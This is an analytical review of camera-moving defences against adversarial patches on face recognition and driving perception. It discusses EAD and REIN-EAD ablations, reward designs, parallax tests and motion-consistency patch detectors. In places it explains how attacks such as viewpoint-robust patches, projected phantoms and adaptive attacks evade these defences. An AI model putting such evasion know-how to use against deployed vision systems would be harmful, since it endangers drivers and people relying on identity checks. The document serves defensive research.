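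$$I(o_t;\, y \mid b_{t-1}) \;\geq\; \log K - \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}$$

A lower loss therefore guarantees that the new view contains more information about the label. Since EAD's training also adjusts the camera movements, it pushes the camera towards informative views. Wu and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the best policy for this objective always chooses the view expected to reduce uncertainty the most. They call this greedy informative exploration.

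EAD's face system actually trains with an ordinary classification loss. An earlier step in the same proof covers that case:

$$I(o_t;\, y \mid b_{t-1}) \;\geq\; H(y\mid b_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat y_t, y)\big]$$

For example, if two people are equally likely before a view, the uncertainty is 0.69 nats. If the average loss after the view is 0.20 nats, the view must contain at least 0.49 nats of information about the person's identity.

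The result is correct, but nothing in the proof is specific to cameras or patches, so it holds for any model that receives a further input and trains with such a loss. The averages also run over the scenes and patches that the model trains on. EAD trains on random-noise patches, so the bound describes how informative the views are when the person wears noise, and it gives no guarantee for a 3DAdv patch.

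The entropy in the theorem is also the uncertainty of an ideal observer who knows how often each kind of scene and patch occurs, not the model's own confidence. Another view can never increase this observer's uncertainty on average, but a particular view can. If the agent is 90% sure of a wrong name and a new view brings this down to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, as it should under a good defence. Wu and colleagues describe the uncertainty caused by a patch as falling monotonically during an episode, but the theorem doesn't require this and a good defence doesn't need it.

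The theorem in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* compares this greedy policy, $\pi^g$, with a long-term policy, $\pi^*$. The definition of the long-term policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\big[H(y) - H(y\mid b_{H-1}, o_H)\big]$$

so it is the policy that removes the most uncertainty by the last step, $H$. (The letter $H$ is the horizon when it stands alone, and the entropy when brackets follow it.) If $\Delta H_\pi$ is the total uncertainty that a policy removes, the theorem states that

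$$\Delta H_{\pi^*} \geq \Delta H_{\pi^g}$$

This follows almost directly from the definition. The maximum is over all policies, including the greedy one, so the best policy is at least as good as the greedy policy.

The printed proof is longer and assumes that the belief update is bijective, meaning that the agent could reconstruct the old belief and the new picture exactly from the new belief. The face system cannot do this because a picture of 112 by 112 pixels takes up about 301,000 bits, while an embedding of 512 numbers at standard precision takes up about 16,000, so many pictures must share an embedding. The paper also lists information lost in the belief update as one reason why the greedy policy falls behind, although the theorem's assumption rules out such loss.

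The theorem is compatible with a gap of zero, so a more useful result would give the size of the gap. The long-term policy has an advantage mainly where a poor view lies on the way to a better one. This should rarely happen with the face camera, which has a range of only 40 degrees from side to side and can probably cross half of that in one movement. Only experiments can show whether long-term planning matters for faces.

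### A confident wrong answer

Robotics engineers also usually rely on uncertainty to choose camera positions, a task called next-best-view planning. Traditional methods minimise entropy or maximise expected information gain, as *Viewpoint Matters* (Yi, 2026) explains. This is reasonable when nobody is trying to deceive the camera, because a model that becomes more certain has usually also become more accurate, but a patch can break the link between certainty and accuracy.

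Suppose an agent gives the right person a probability of 60% and then moves to a view where the patch works very well. It now gives the wrong person 99%. Its entropy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.06, so a reward for reducing entropy would count this as a success. The prediction loss, which depends on the right answer, has risen from 0.51 to 4.61. With REIN-EAD's discount factor of 0.95, the two possible rewards for this movement are

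$$0.67 - 0.95\times 0.06 \approx +0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.51 - 0.95\times 4.61 \approx -3.87$$

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* tests both kinds of reward and a simpler one, given only when the agent assigns the right person a probability above 95%. This simpler kind of reward has long been used in this field. The agent in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), an early system that learned where to look within an image, received 1 if its final classification was correct and 0 otherwise.

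The table gives accuracy on clean faces and attack success rates for impersonation, all in percent. The GenAP and 3DAdv attacks both search for a patch among the outputs of an image generator, but only 3DAdv prepares its patch for changes of viewpoint.

| Reward for the policy | Accuracy | MIM | EoT | GenAP | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower entropy | 88.67 | 3.15 | 2.11 | 4.21 | 11.42 |
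| Right answer above 95% | 88.62 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 5.94 | 10.86 |
| Lower loss (reward comparison) | 89.03 | 2.10 | 3.15 | 7.37 | 4.21 |
| Lower loss (main results) | 89.03 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 3.15 | 7.37 |

The last two rows should be identical, since they describe the same system under the same attacks. But the row from the reward comparison looks shifted one column to the left. It lacks the EoT figure of 1.06%, the next two numbers are each a column early, and the 4.21% under 3DAdv is the main results' figure for an adaptive attack. The correct 3DAdv figure is therefore almost certainly 7.37%.

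With this correction, rewarding lower entropy still does worse against 3DAdv (11.42% versus 7.37%). The paper's explanation is that this reward does not use the right answer and can therefore encourage confident mistakes. That is very plausible, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. Each figure comes from about 100 pairs of faces, so the difference is roughly four attempts, about the size of the expected sampling error.

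The test is also mild, because the perception model learned from labelled examples under all three rewards, and only the policy was ever trained without them. An agent that also trained its perception on entropy would probably be much easier to mislead.

The reward for a right answer above 95% failed for a different reason. It gives the agent no credit for partial progress, and training with it was unstable and levelled off at a high loss. Training with either of the other two rewards brought the loss close to zero within about 4,000 iterations.

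### Taking the defence apart

The best evidence on what makes EAD work comes from an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. Wu and colleagues published the first version, and *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* extended it. The figures show the percentage of impersonation attacks that succeeded.

| Setup | MIM | EoT | GenAP | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
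| Random movement, passive model | 4.17 | 5.05 | 8.33 | 76.77 |
| Random movement, learned fusion | 18.13 | 18.62 | 22.19 | 30.77 |
| Learned movement and fusion | 3.09 | 4.12 | 7.23 | 11.34 |
| The same with noise patches in training (EAD) | 4.12 | 3.07 | 5.15 | 7.21 |
| Multi-step training | 2.12 | 3.19 | 5.33 | 12.77 |
| The same with one-step patches | 3.22 | 3.03 | 5.15 | 13.18 |
| The same with fully optimised patches (REIN-EAD) | 2.10 | 1.06 | 3.15 | 7.37 |

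(The papers' tables disagree on whether the undefended figure for 3DAdv is 98% or 89%, apparently because someone swapped the figures for impersonation and dodging.)

The full system does best in the 3DAdv column. When the camera moves at random and a passive face matcher combines the views as a simple ensemble, the attack still succeeds 76.77% of the time, as the Bayesian example would suggest for a patch that works from most angles. Replacing the ensemble with the learned fusion network lowers the rate to 30.77%, and letting the learned policy choose the movements lowers it further to 11.34%. Adding noise patches to the training data lowers it to 7.21%.

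Learned fusion causes the largest drop in the attack success rate, at 46 percentage points. But fusion and the policy stop similar shares of the attacks that were still succeeding, 60% and 63% respectively. Both therefore seem essential against this attack.

The noise patches contribute less than their prominence in the EAD paper suggests. The difference between the two figures, 11 and 7 successes in 97 attempts, could easily be chance. So this comparison gives little support to the claim that noise stands in for every possible patch, which is also doubtful in theory.

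Random movement with the passive model lowers the success rate of the other three attacks from nearly 100% to between 4% and 8%. The complete EAD system does about equally well, at 3% to 5%. These patches are not designed for a camera that moves around the face, so a few pictures from slightly different angles defeat most of them. A defender who expects only such patches could get nearly all of the benefit by moving the camera at random, without training anything.

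More surprisingly, learned fusion without the learned policy made the system worse against these three attacks. MIM's success rate rose from about 4% to 18%, and the other two rose by similar amounts. These increases are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they are probably real. Wu and colleagues don't explain them. Perhaps a fusion network trained on clean faces gives a misleading view too much weight because its training data contained none, whereas a simple ensemble dilutes it. With the policy added, the rates fell back to between 3% and 7%.

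The improvement in the policy row may come partly from a better perception model rather than better camera movements, because EAD trains the policy and the perception model jointly. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the trained system's movements with random ones and left every weight the same. With random movements, the agent could not undo the patch's effect on the similarity between two faces, even when it took more steps. This is good evidence that the chosen views matter to EAD, though the fusion network was trained on views that the learned policy selected, and random views may have worked badly for that reason alone.

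The ablation does not test the passive ensemble on the views that the learned policy chose. This test would show how much good camera positions achieve without learned fusion. If the attack success rate fell from 76.77% to, say, 20%, most of the defence would come from finding the angles where the patch fails.

More steps do not help indefinitely either. EAD trains with a horizon of four steps, so its transformer is never trained to combine a longer series of views. Its accuracy on clean faces rises up to four steps and then falls.

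The lower part of the table shows the effects of the changes in REIN-EAD. Multi-step training, which replaces EAD's greedy updates with reinforcement learning over the whole episode, did not reduce the success rate of 3DAdv, which was 12.77% compared with 11.34% for the greedy policy. The success rates of the other three attacks each fell by one or two points. The clearest gain was against an adaptive attack, whose success rate fell from 15.63% to 6.38%. But REIN-EAD's horizon is 16 steps, four times as long as EAD's, so the ablation can't show whether the gains come from better planning or from more views. The paper also reports that the patch's effect falls more steadily from step to step under REIN-EAD, while under EAD it tends to oscillate.

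Against 3DAdv, the strongest standard attack, the patches used in REIN-EAD's training seem to matter more than long-term planning. Training with patches made in a single gradient step left the attack's success rate at 13.18%, while fully optimised patches lowered it to 7.37%, practically the same as EAD's 7.21%. REIN-EAD's longer planning horizon, new training method and more realistic patches therefore brought no measurable improvement over EAD for impersonation under this attack.

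### How much of the patch disappears from the side

A camera can also reduce the effect of a patch by looking at it from an angle. A flat patch of width $w$, seen from an angle $\alpha$ to the side, has an apparent width of about

$$w' = w\cos\alpha$$

A flat patch looks narrower when viewed from an angle, an effect called foreshortening. At 20 degrees from head-on the patch keeps 94% of its width, at 45 degrees 71%, and at 60 degrees 50%. At 90 degrees it disappears. Foreshortening degrades the pattern before the patch disappears, because it squeezes the details together. If one column of the pattern fills one column of pixels from the front, then at 60 degrees each column of pixels averages two columns of the pattern.

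The face camera doesn't move far enough for foreshortening to shrink the patch much. Even at the limits of its range, 20 degrees to the side and 14 degrees up or down, the patch keeps about 91% of its apparent area ($0.94 \times 0.97$). Foreshortening alone therefore explains very little of EAD's success on faces.

The limits also help explain why random movement fails against 3DAdv, whose patches are optimised for angles of up to 15 degrees. If the random positions are spread evenly over the allowed range, on average about three out of four views will fall within the angles the attacker prepared for, and any others will be at most five degrees outside them.

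A learned policy can do better by deliberately going to the edge of the range, and there is some sign that EAD's policy does this. Both papers argue that EAD's resistance to adaptive attacks shows that it has not merely learned a shortcut to viewpoints that neutralise the patch. Yet Wu and colleagues also say that, in their example episodes, the agent chooses a distinct viewpoint while keeping to a perspective where the patch is least effective. This is a legitimate strategy, but it would make the defence depend on the attacker leaving such a view within the agent's reach.

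For objects other than faces, the camera can move far enough to the side that it may avoid the patch. It can move 90 degrees either way around both the scanned objects in REIN-EAD's tests and EAD's generated cars. The published component ablation covers only faces, so it is unknown how much of the reported robustness for cars and everyday objects comes from fusing views that contain the patch and how much comes from moving to views that avoid it. A baseline with random movement would be especially useful for these objects.

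### Looking again without moving

Some models look at a single image several times. Because the camera does not move, these models help to separate the benefit of new evidence from the benefit of processing the same evidence repeatedly.

Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, built a classifier that examines one unchanged image over several steps. An image network runs once and produces a 28 by 28 grid of local features. At each step, a second network with a memory selects which positions to attend to, takes a weighted sum of their features and updates its memory. After the last step, it classifies the image. They trained the whole system adversarially against faint noise spread over the image, which could change each colour value by up to 16/255.

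More steps made the model more robust. With 16 steps, it withstood a 1,000-round attack better than ResNet-152 withstood a 100-round attack. ResNet-152 is a large standard classifier that was given the same kind of training. The two-step version also beat ResNet-152, even though it chooses its first look before receiving any information about the image. The benefit therefore comes partly from passing the evidence through a narrow attention step and partly from repeating that step.

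The attacks on this model also looked different. In one example, the noise that made the model classify a picture of a wallet as a beaver contained a visible beaver's head. Zoran and colleagues found that such attacks often draw the model's attention away from the main object. An adversarial patch has much the same effect when it stands out more than anything else in the picture.

Looking at the same image repeatedly cannot add information that the image does not contain, so this gain must come from better use of the evidence. Some of EAD's gain could have the same origin, because its transformer also processes a series of inputs and can learn to discount some of them. A simple control would be to give EAD the same picture four times, but the ablation does not include this. The comparison with Zoran and colleagues also has limits, because their image network went through adversarial training,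 while EAD's stays frozen and vulnerable.

Other models cut smaller pictures, or glimpses, out of the original. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy tested two of them, neither trained to resist attacks, in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024). GFNet first processes a reduced version of the whole image, then up to three small crops whose positions a policy network chooses. FALcon starts from 20 fixed points, enlarges a window around each promising point until the window contains the whole object, and classifies the most confident window.

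The attacks again added faint noise to the whole image, this time computed on other classifiers and transferred. With noise computed on ResNet-34, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 31.46% of the images correctly, FALcon 49.83% and GFNet 57.82%. With noise computed on ResNet-50 itself, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to zero, while FALcon still classified 37.54% correctly and GFNet 51.85%.

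This result is weaker support for taking several glimpses than it seems, because a large part of GFNet's advantage comes from shrinking the image, which blurs the noise, rather than from where it looks. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried shrinking the attacked images to 96 by 96 pixels, the size GFNet works with, before giving them to the ordinary ResNet-50. This alone raised its accuracy from 31.46% to 46.03% for the first kind of noise, and from zero to 46.00% for the second.

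When the attacker computed the noise after the images were shrunk, GFNet still did better than ResNet-50, classifying 34.40% of images correctly against 13.24% with noise from ResNet-34. Some of this difference comes from GFNet's training on images of the reduced size, 96 by 96 pixels. On clean images of that size, GFNet classified 75.88% correctly and ResNet-50 only 52.42%. GFNet therefore kept 45% of its clean accuracy under attack and ResNet-50 kept 25%, which is a smaller advantage than the headline figure of two to three times.

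FALcon shows more directly why different starting points can help. On attacked images, fewer of its 20 starting points led to a correct classification than on clean ones, but usually some still did, because the noise did not affect all parts of the image equally. The same should be true of a patch in the corner of a large scene, because a crop can leave it out completely. Cropping is less promising against adversarial glasses, because a crop that leaves out the glasses also leaves out the eyes. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test physical patches, and their attacker knew nothing about the glimpse models.

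### Choosing views when nobody is attacking

Well-chosen views are also useful without an attacker. In *See, Act, Adapt* (ICML 2026), Tang, Cai and colleagues worked with vision models that do well on ordinary internet photographs but worse in indoor three-dimensional scenes. The usual remedy, retraining the model on new labelled data, is expensive and can make it lose earlier abilities. They instead left the vision models unchanged and trained an agent to move to better viewpoints. The training used guidance from a model that processes both images and text, and no new human labels.

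*See, Act, Adapt* reports that the agent's chosen views consistently improved results on all three tasks it learned: finding an object from a written description, marking the pixels that belong to an object, and estimating the three-dimensional box around it. The setup closely resembles EAD's, with a frozen image network and a learned policy, so its success makes it more plausible that EAD's policy has learned something generally useful and not only a trick against patches.

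The EAD ablation's results on clean faces are less encouraging about learned movement. The passive matcher identified 88.86% of the 2,000 test pairs correctly from one view and 90.38% with random movement, while the complete EAD system, which uses learned movement, reached 90.45%. The difference between random and learned movement is far too small to be meaningful. The face camera moves within a narrow range around a face that is already visible, so almost any second picture of an unpatched face is about as good as another. Indoors, a step to the side can bring a hidden object into view.

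## Can an agent detect a patch by comparing views?

EAD and REIN-EAD return a name, a class or a box, but they don't report whether a patch is in view. When the fusion network gives a patched picture little weight, the output doesn't show it. Other methods raise an alarm, so that a guard can check the visitor in person or an operator can record the attack. An agent that can detect which pictures contain a patch can also discard them, which in the example of Anna and Ben left odds of 25 to 1 for the right person.

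Trying to detect patches introduces a new kind of error, the false alarm. A detector has to decide whether a scene contains an attack, and it will wrongly flag some harmless scenes. A system that only discounts misleading views avoids this error because it never has to make that decision.

Most of these detectors protect cars. They get different views because the car is already moving or because it carries several cameras. None of the detectors below chooses a movement to check a suspected patch, so they are not active in the way that EAD is.

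### Predictions that change when the object has not

*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives an example with seven video frames. The car recognises a stop sign in the first three and begins to slow down. From the fourth frame on, the attacker changes the label to a speed-limit sign, and conventional driving software would then ignore the stop sign. A language model that receives all seven frames can identify the switch as inconsistent, because a stop sign does not become a speed-limit sign as a car approaches it.

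*AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to find inconsistencies of this kind between the overlapping views of the car's left, centre and right cameras, and between successive moments. Comparing cameras works best when an attack disturbs their images differently, but a printed patch is part of the scene, and neighbouring cameras see it from almost the same direction. Two cameras one metre apart view an object 20 metres away at angles that differ by about 3 degrees, well within the range of angles over which a viewpoint-robust patch such as 3DAdv works.

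Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, compare frames in a way that allows for ordinary movement:

1. Estimate the optical flow, which is how far each pixel has moved between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. Shift the pixels of the earlier frame accordingly, with a little random noise added to the flow. The result is a pseudo-frame, a prediction of what the current frame should look like.
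3. Run the vision model on the pseudo-frame and on the real frame.
4. Raise an alarm if the two outputs differ too much.

AdvIT detected more than 95% of frames attacked with faint noise spread over the image. The detection rate stayed almost the same when an adaptive attacker optimised the noise to fool the model on both the real frame and the pseudo-frames, averaging over 30 random samples of the flow noise at each step.

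A printed patch is already present in the earlier frame, and the optical flow carries it along with the object, so AdvIT's pseudo-frame and the real frame contain the same patch and produce the same wrong answer. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller et al., 2023) raises this objection to AdvIT, and AdvIT's own supplement supports it. For object detectors, AdvIT compares only how well the boxes overlap and ignores their class labels, so a patch that turns "truck" into "person" without moving the box leaves no signal to detect.

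Detection also got worse as the noise got stronger. Xiao and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one. For object detection with one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 98.3% to 83.5% when the limit on the noise rose from 2 to 32 colour levels, whereas a patch can use all 255. Using five earlier frames brought the AUC back to about 95%.

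A camera that moves around a face has the same difficulty. If 3DAdv's success rate of 88.35% on nearby views applied independently to each of EAD's four pictures, the patch would succeed in all four 61% of the time, and in those cases an alarm based on disagreement between the pictures would not go off. The real figure is probably higher, because the errors are correlated.

Patches for road scenes may leave even less disagreement between views. *MotionPatch* (2026) optimises its patch over moving driving scenes and accounts for the local light in each view. In digital tests, its success rate was close to 100% at 25 metres and stayed high from every angle, though it was slightly lower from the side.

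Lowering the threshold would catch smaller disagreements, but predictions also differ between harmless frames. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (Shankar, 2021) tested classifiers on unmodified video frames and found a substantially larger loss of accuracy than an earlier study had.

Disagreement can also appear within a single picture. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of an object detector and a model that outlines each object, since both should find the same things. A patch that fools the detector consistently from every angle may not fool the other model in the same way.

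### A label that does not fit the motion

If every view gives the same wrong label, the alarm needs evidence from another source, such as the way the object moves. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes one of the newest detectors of this kind. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame, and the method computes its position, size, speed and acceleration. One part of a network predicts the object's class from these numbers and another part predicts it from appearance. The alarm depends on the gap between the two predictions:

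$$E = D(P_{\text{motion}}\,\|\,P_{\text{look}}) + D(P_{\text{look}}\,\|\,P_{\text{motion}}), \qquad D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the appearance prediction is 90% car and 10% pedestrian, and the motion prediction is 80% car and 20% pedestrian, $E$ is about 0.08. If a patch changes the appearance prediction to 30% car and 70% pedestrian, and the motion prediction stays the same, $E$ rises to about 1.12.

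The threshold is 0.2, chosen to keep false alarms below 5%. Above it, the method replaces the appearance label with the motion label. In the paper's example tracks, harmless objects stay near 0.05 and patched objects reach 0.6 to 0.9. A car that brakes sharply can briefly cross the threshold without any attack.

PercepGuard, the earlier attack detector by Man and colleagues, uses less information. A recurrent network takes only the position, height and width of the object's box over time and predicts a class. If this class differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames, a sixth of a second of ordinary video, are enough.

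Box movements alone can be ambiguous. When one car follows another at 30 mph, the car in front stays in the middle of the picture, much like a pedestrian standing in front of a parked car. If an attacker also makes the box tall and narrow, it looks fairly convincingly like a pedestrian's. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, since no pedestrian keeps pace with a car at 30 mph. Detection of adaptive attacks was 85.7% on real driving videos without this information, and 99.4% in a simulator with it.

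Detection depended most on accurate data about the car's own speed. If the attacker could also falsify the relative speed, detection fell only to 97.9%, but falsifying the car's own speed lowered it to 85.3%. This is encouraging for active perception, because an agent that chooses its movements also knows what they were.

In real driving tests, Man and colleagues put a monitor on the back of a vehicle or projected images onto it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including every optimised patch. The two it missed were ordinary pictures of people, shown while both vehicles moved at 2 mph, which is a normal speed for a pedestrian. A household robot or a camera on an arm moves that slowly most of the time, so the results for cars probably don't apply to either.

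*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds estimates of an object's three-dimensional size, surface texture, behaviour and effect on other traffic. For example, a driver behind a patched car still keeps a distance from it, whatever label the patch produces. Removing the size estimate caused the largest drop in the share of attacked objects that PhySense relabelled correctly, from 98.3% to 70.2%. Without the behaviour model, the share was 83.3%.

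| Detector | False alarms | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard (Man and colleagues) | 5% | over 99% detected | 85.7% detected; 99.4% with speeds |
| PhySense (Yu and colleagues) | 0–5% | over 99% detected | 12% of attacks got through at least once |
| *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* | below 5% (target) | 92.1% relabelled correctly | 72.4% relabelled correctly |

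The adaptive attacks in the table differ in strength. In the test of the 2026 method, the attacker could compute gradients through the detector and the defence together, but could not alter the tracking software. Some steps in PhySense have no gradient, so Yu and colleagues attacked it with a genetic algorithm, which tries many patterns and recombines the best ones. This search is slow, and they acknowledge that an attacker with enough time and computing power could still find patches that work, so the 12% is better read as a lower limit.

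PhySense also did well on video that a Tesla Model 3 recorded near real patched vehicles. Its accuracy was slightly lower than on the standard datasets because passing traffic sometimes blocked the view.

Other teams have tested PercepGuard more than the other defences, and their results are much worse than those in its own paper. When Yu and colleagues ran it on their data, it detected 95.9% of the attacks but raised false alarms on 23.3% of harmless objects. They found that a real patch often fails in some frames, which leaves gaps in the track and makes the object seem to jump. PercepGuard also mistook some slow cyclists for vehicles. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 attacked sequences and measured an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard, where 1 would mean it caught every attack with no false alarms.

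*FlyTrap* (2025) attacked drones that follow a target by camera, using a pattern designed to keep the tracked boxes consistent over time. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of these attacks. Its false-alarm rate is about 5%, so an alarm was slightly less likely during an attack than without one.

Other detectors use more detailed evidence than a bounding box. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man et al., 2024) checks whether an object's visible parts fit its label, and reports that adaptive attacks need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking.

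An attack can also leave the label unchanged. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts an object's bounding box slightly to make a car mispredict where the object is going. PercepGuard looks for contradictions between an object's label and its motion, so it is unsurprising that it flagged 4 of 400 such scenes.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) makes the observer's movement part of the attack. Its static camouflage has a different effect from each viewing angle, so the estimated box drifts smoothly as the angle changes, and the driving software brakes for a movement that never happened. The false motion is coherent from frame to frame, so checking for jumps or jitter would find little. This is a problem for an active agent, because collecting more views would also collect more of the false trajectory.

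### A flat picture of a solid object

Some attacks show the camera an object that isn't there. *bAdvertisement* (2022) defines a phantom as a two-dimensional representation of an object that deceives a driver-assistance system. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a pedestrian projected onto the road made Tesla's autopilot brake, and a projected road sign made a Mobileye 630, a commercial driver-assistance device, issue false notifications. A phantom need not be an adversarial patch, because it can simply look like the real object.

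A moving camera can expose a phantom through parallax, the difference in how far near and distant points shift in the picture. If the camera moves sideways by a distance $b$, a point at distance $Z$ shifts by about

$$\Delta x = \frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Take $f = 1000$ and a sideways movement of half a metre. A real pedestrian 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels, and the wall 10 metres behind shifts by 25. If the pedestrian is only a picture on that wall, both shift by 25.

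A picture on the road is slightly harder to test, because parts of the road are at different distances from the camera. But a single 3 by 3 matrix, called a homography, relates the two views of any flat surface. Four matched points determine the matrix, which predicts where every other point on the surface should appear. The points of a flat picture will match these predictions, but a real person's arms, face and feet will not.

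The test works only if the camera moves far enough. If the camera moves sideways by $b$, the front and back of an object of depth $d$ at distance $Z$ shift in the image by amounts that differ by roughly $f\,b\,d/Z^2$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving half a metre gives a difference of 0.4 pixels for a pedestrian 30 centimetres deep and 20 metres away, which is too small to measure reliably. Moving a full metre at a distance of 5 metres gives a difference of 12 pixels. An agent that can choose to step sideways could therefore distinguish a flat patch from a real pedestrian when a car driving straight towards the object may not be able to do so in time.

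Turning the camera on the spot does not produce parallax. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026), which uses parallax between two layers of fine lines to prove that a video is genuine, shows that the camera has to change position. EAD's camera does change position, but the embeddings that reach its fusion network contain no map of how points shifted between views, so EAD is poorly equipped to use parallax.

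*Phantom of the ADAS* presents GhostBusters, a defence that uses ordinary camera images and needs no special movement. Four small neural networks assess an object's light, context, surface and depth, and the system combines their results. In the paper's test, it detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. The paper also tests it against adversarial attacks.

Even a reliable depth measurement may not change what a car does. According to Power Systems Design, the researchers behind the phantom attacks noted that depth sensors can already distinguish flat objects from solid ones. They suspect that the cars brake anyway under a "better safe than sorry" policy. That policy is reasonable if failing to detect a pedestrian is far worse than stopping unnecessarily.

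Flatness also does not reveal a fake when the real object is flat. *bAdvertisement* hides a road sign inside a printed advertisement, where drivers are unlikely to notice it. A real road sign is also a flat printed surface, so parallax cannot distinguish the two. The detector would have to use the sign's size, its height above the road or the lack of a post.

Depth also doesn't help much against a patch on a solid object. If Anna wears patterned glasses, parallax will show a real head with real glasses, and the matcher will still return "Ben". Tests for fake faces have the same gap. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) explains that methods based on blinking and head movement typically need several seconds of video, while depth and infrared sensors can be very robust but require extra hardware. Either approach could expose a printed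 photograph of Ben, but Anna would pass both because she blinks and has a three-dimensional face.

### After the alarm

Because attacks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% means that most alarms will be false. If one in 1,000 tracked objects carries a patch and the detector catches 99% of patches, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. A car cannot brake at every alarm, but a guard at a door with few visitors could check one person in twenty without much trouble.

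Detecting an attack also doesn't recover the correct label. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) makes this criticism of AdvIT, which only detects attacks. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) adds a repair step that rebuilds the attacked frames from clean neighbouring ones. This works well for noise in a few frames, but a printed patch usually appears in the neighbouring frames too.

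The motion-based methods can suggest a new label because they choose among only five classes: bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks. These classes differ a lot in size and movement, though PhySense still confuses cars with trucks. But the way Anna's head moves past a camera reveals very little about who she is. After an alarm, the system can refuse to name her, but it needs an uncorrupted view to identify her. Learned fusion at least attempts to identify her.

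Patches that hide an object cause a further problem, because if the detector never draws a box around a person, the tracker has nothing to follow and there is no label to check against the person's motion. Man and colleagues designed PercepGuard for objects that the detector finds but mislabels, so it would never check a person who wears a hiding patch from the first frame.

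## How well does the defence work in simulation?

EAD and REIN-EAD do not raise alarms, so their tests measure how often the final answer is right when a patch is in view. All the tests were run in simulation, on reconstructed faces, scanned objects and virtual vehicles. Most of the attacks were designed against the network without its defence, so a defence should at least withstand them.

### Faces

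The face tests use CelebA-3D, the set of heads that Wu and colleagues reconstructed from photographs with EG3D. For each of 100 pairs of faces, the attacker optimises a patch that covers 8% of the picture. The two faces belong to different people in an impersonation test and to the same person in a dodging test. A separate set of 2,000 pairs without patches measures ordinary accuracy.

The table gives accuracy and attack success rates in percent. The averages cover the four white-box attacks: MIM, EoT, GenAP and 3DAdv. SAC and PatchZero each appear twice, once for a version trained on random noise and once for a version trained on adversarial patches.

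| Defence | Accuracy | Impersonation, average | Impersonation, 3DAdv | Dodging, average | Dodging, 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 99.3 | 98.0 |
| JPEG compression | 90.0 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 83.5 | 19.1 | 30.6 | 63.5 | 77.9 |
| SAC (noise) | 86.8 | 36.9 | 64.6 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| PatchZero (noise) | 87.6 | 28.6 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 57.1 |
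| SAC (adversarial) | 80.6 | 11.8 | 22.1 | 80.7 | 85.9 |
| PatchZero (adversarial) | 85.9 | 13.2 | 27.3 | 11.8 | 20.4 |
| DOA | 79.6 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 81.5 | 95.5 |
| EAD | 90.5 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 13.7 |
| REIN-EAD | 89.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

Wu and colleagues summarise EAD's performance as a 95% reduction in the average attack success rate. They don't show the calculation, but the impersonation figures reproduce it:

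$$\frac{100+100+99+89}{4}=97.0, \qquad \frac{4.12+3.09+5.15+7.21}{4}\approx 4.9, \qquad 1-\frac{4.9}{97.0}\approx 95\%$$

Using 98%, the other published figure for 3DAdv on the undefended matcher, also gives a 95% reduction. For the dodging attacks, the reduction is 96%. Including the adaptive attack in each average lowers these reductions to 94% and 92% respectively.

This average makes the defence look stronger than it is because three of the four attacks are not designed for a camera that moves around a face, and random movement alone stops most of them. EAD still does very well against 3DAdv, which is designed for this, reducing successful impersonation by about 92% and successful dodging by about 86%. SAC trained on adversarial patches reduces the average impersonation success rate by 88%, but leaves more than twice as many successful attacks as EAD.

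SAC defends poorly against dodging because its completion step enlarges the area it blanks out, which on a face often removes the eyes and nose as well as the patch. The wearer then no longer resembles anyone, which stops impersonation but helps the wearer dodge recognition. PatchZero uses the same patch finder without the completion step, and its average dodging rate is 11.8%, compared with 80.7% for SAC.

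The result for DOA, the adversarial training method, is probably not a fair test. Its training patches for faces went through 10 rounds of optimisation with a step of 2/255, so each colour value could move by at most 8% of its range, compared with 88% in the pixel-based attacks. In the later tests on scanned objects, DOA's training used 30 rounds with a step of 8/255, and attacks on it succeeded only about 7% of the time.

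The comparison also omits newer single-image defences such as PBCAT. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes a lightweight defence for small devices that restores accuracy under attack almost to its level on clean images, but no published work compares it with EAD or REIN-EAD.

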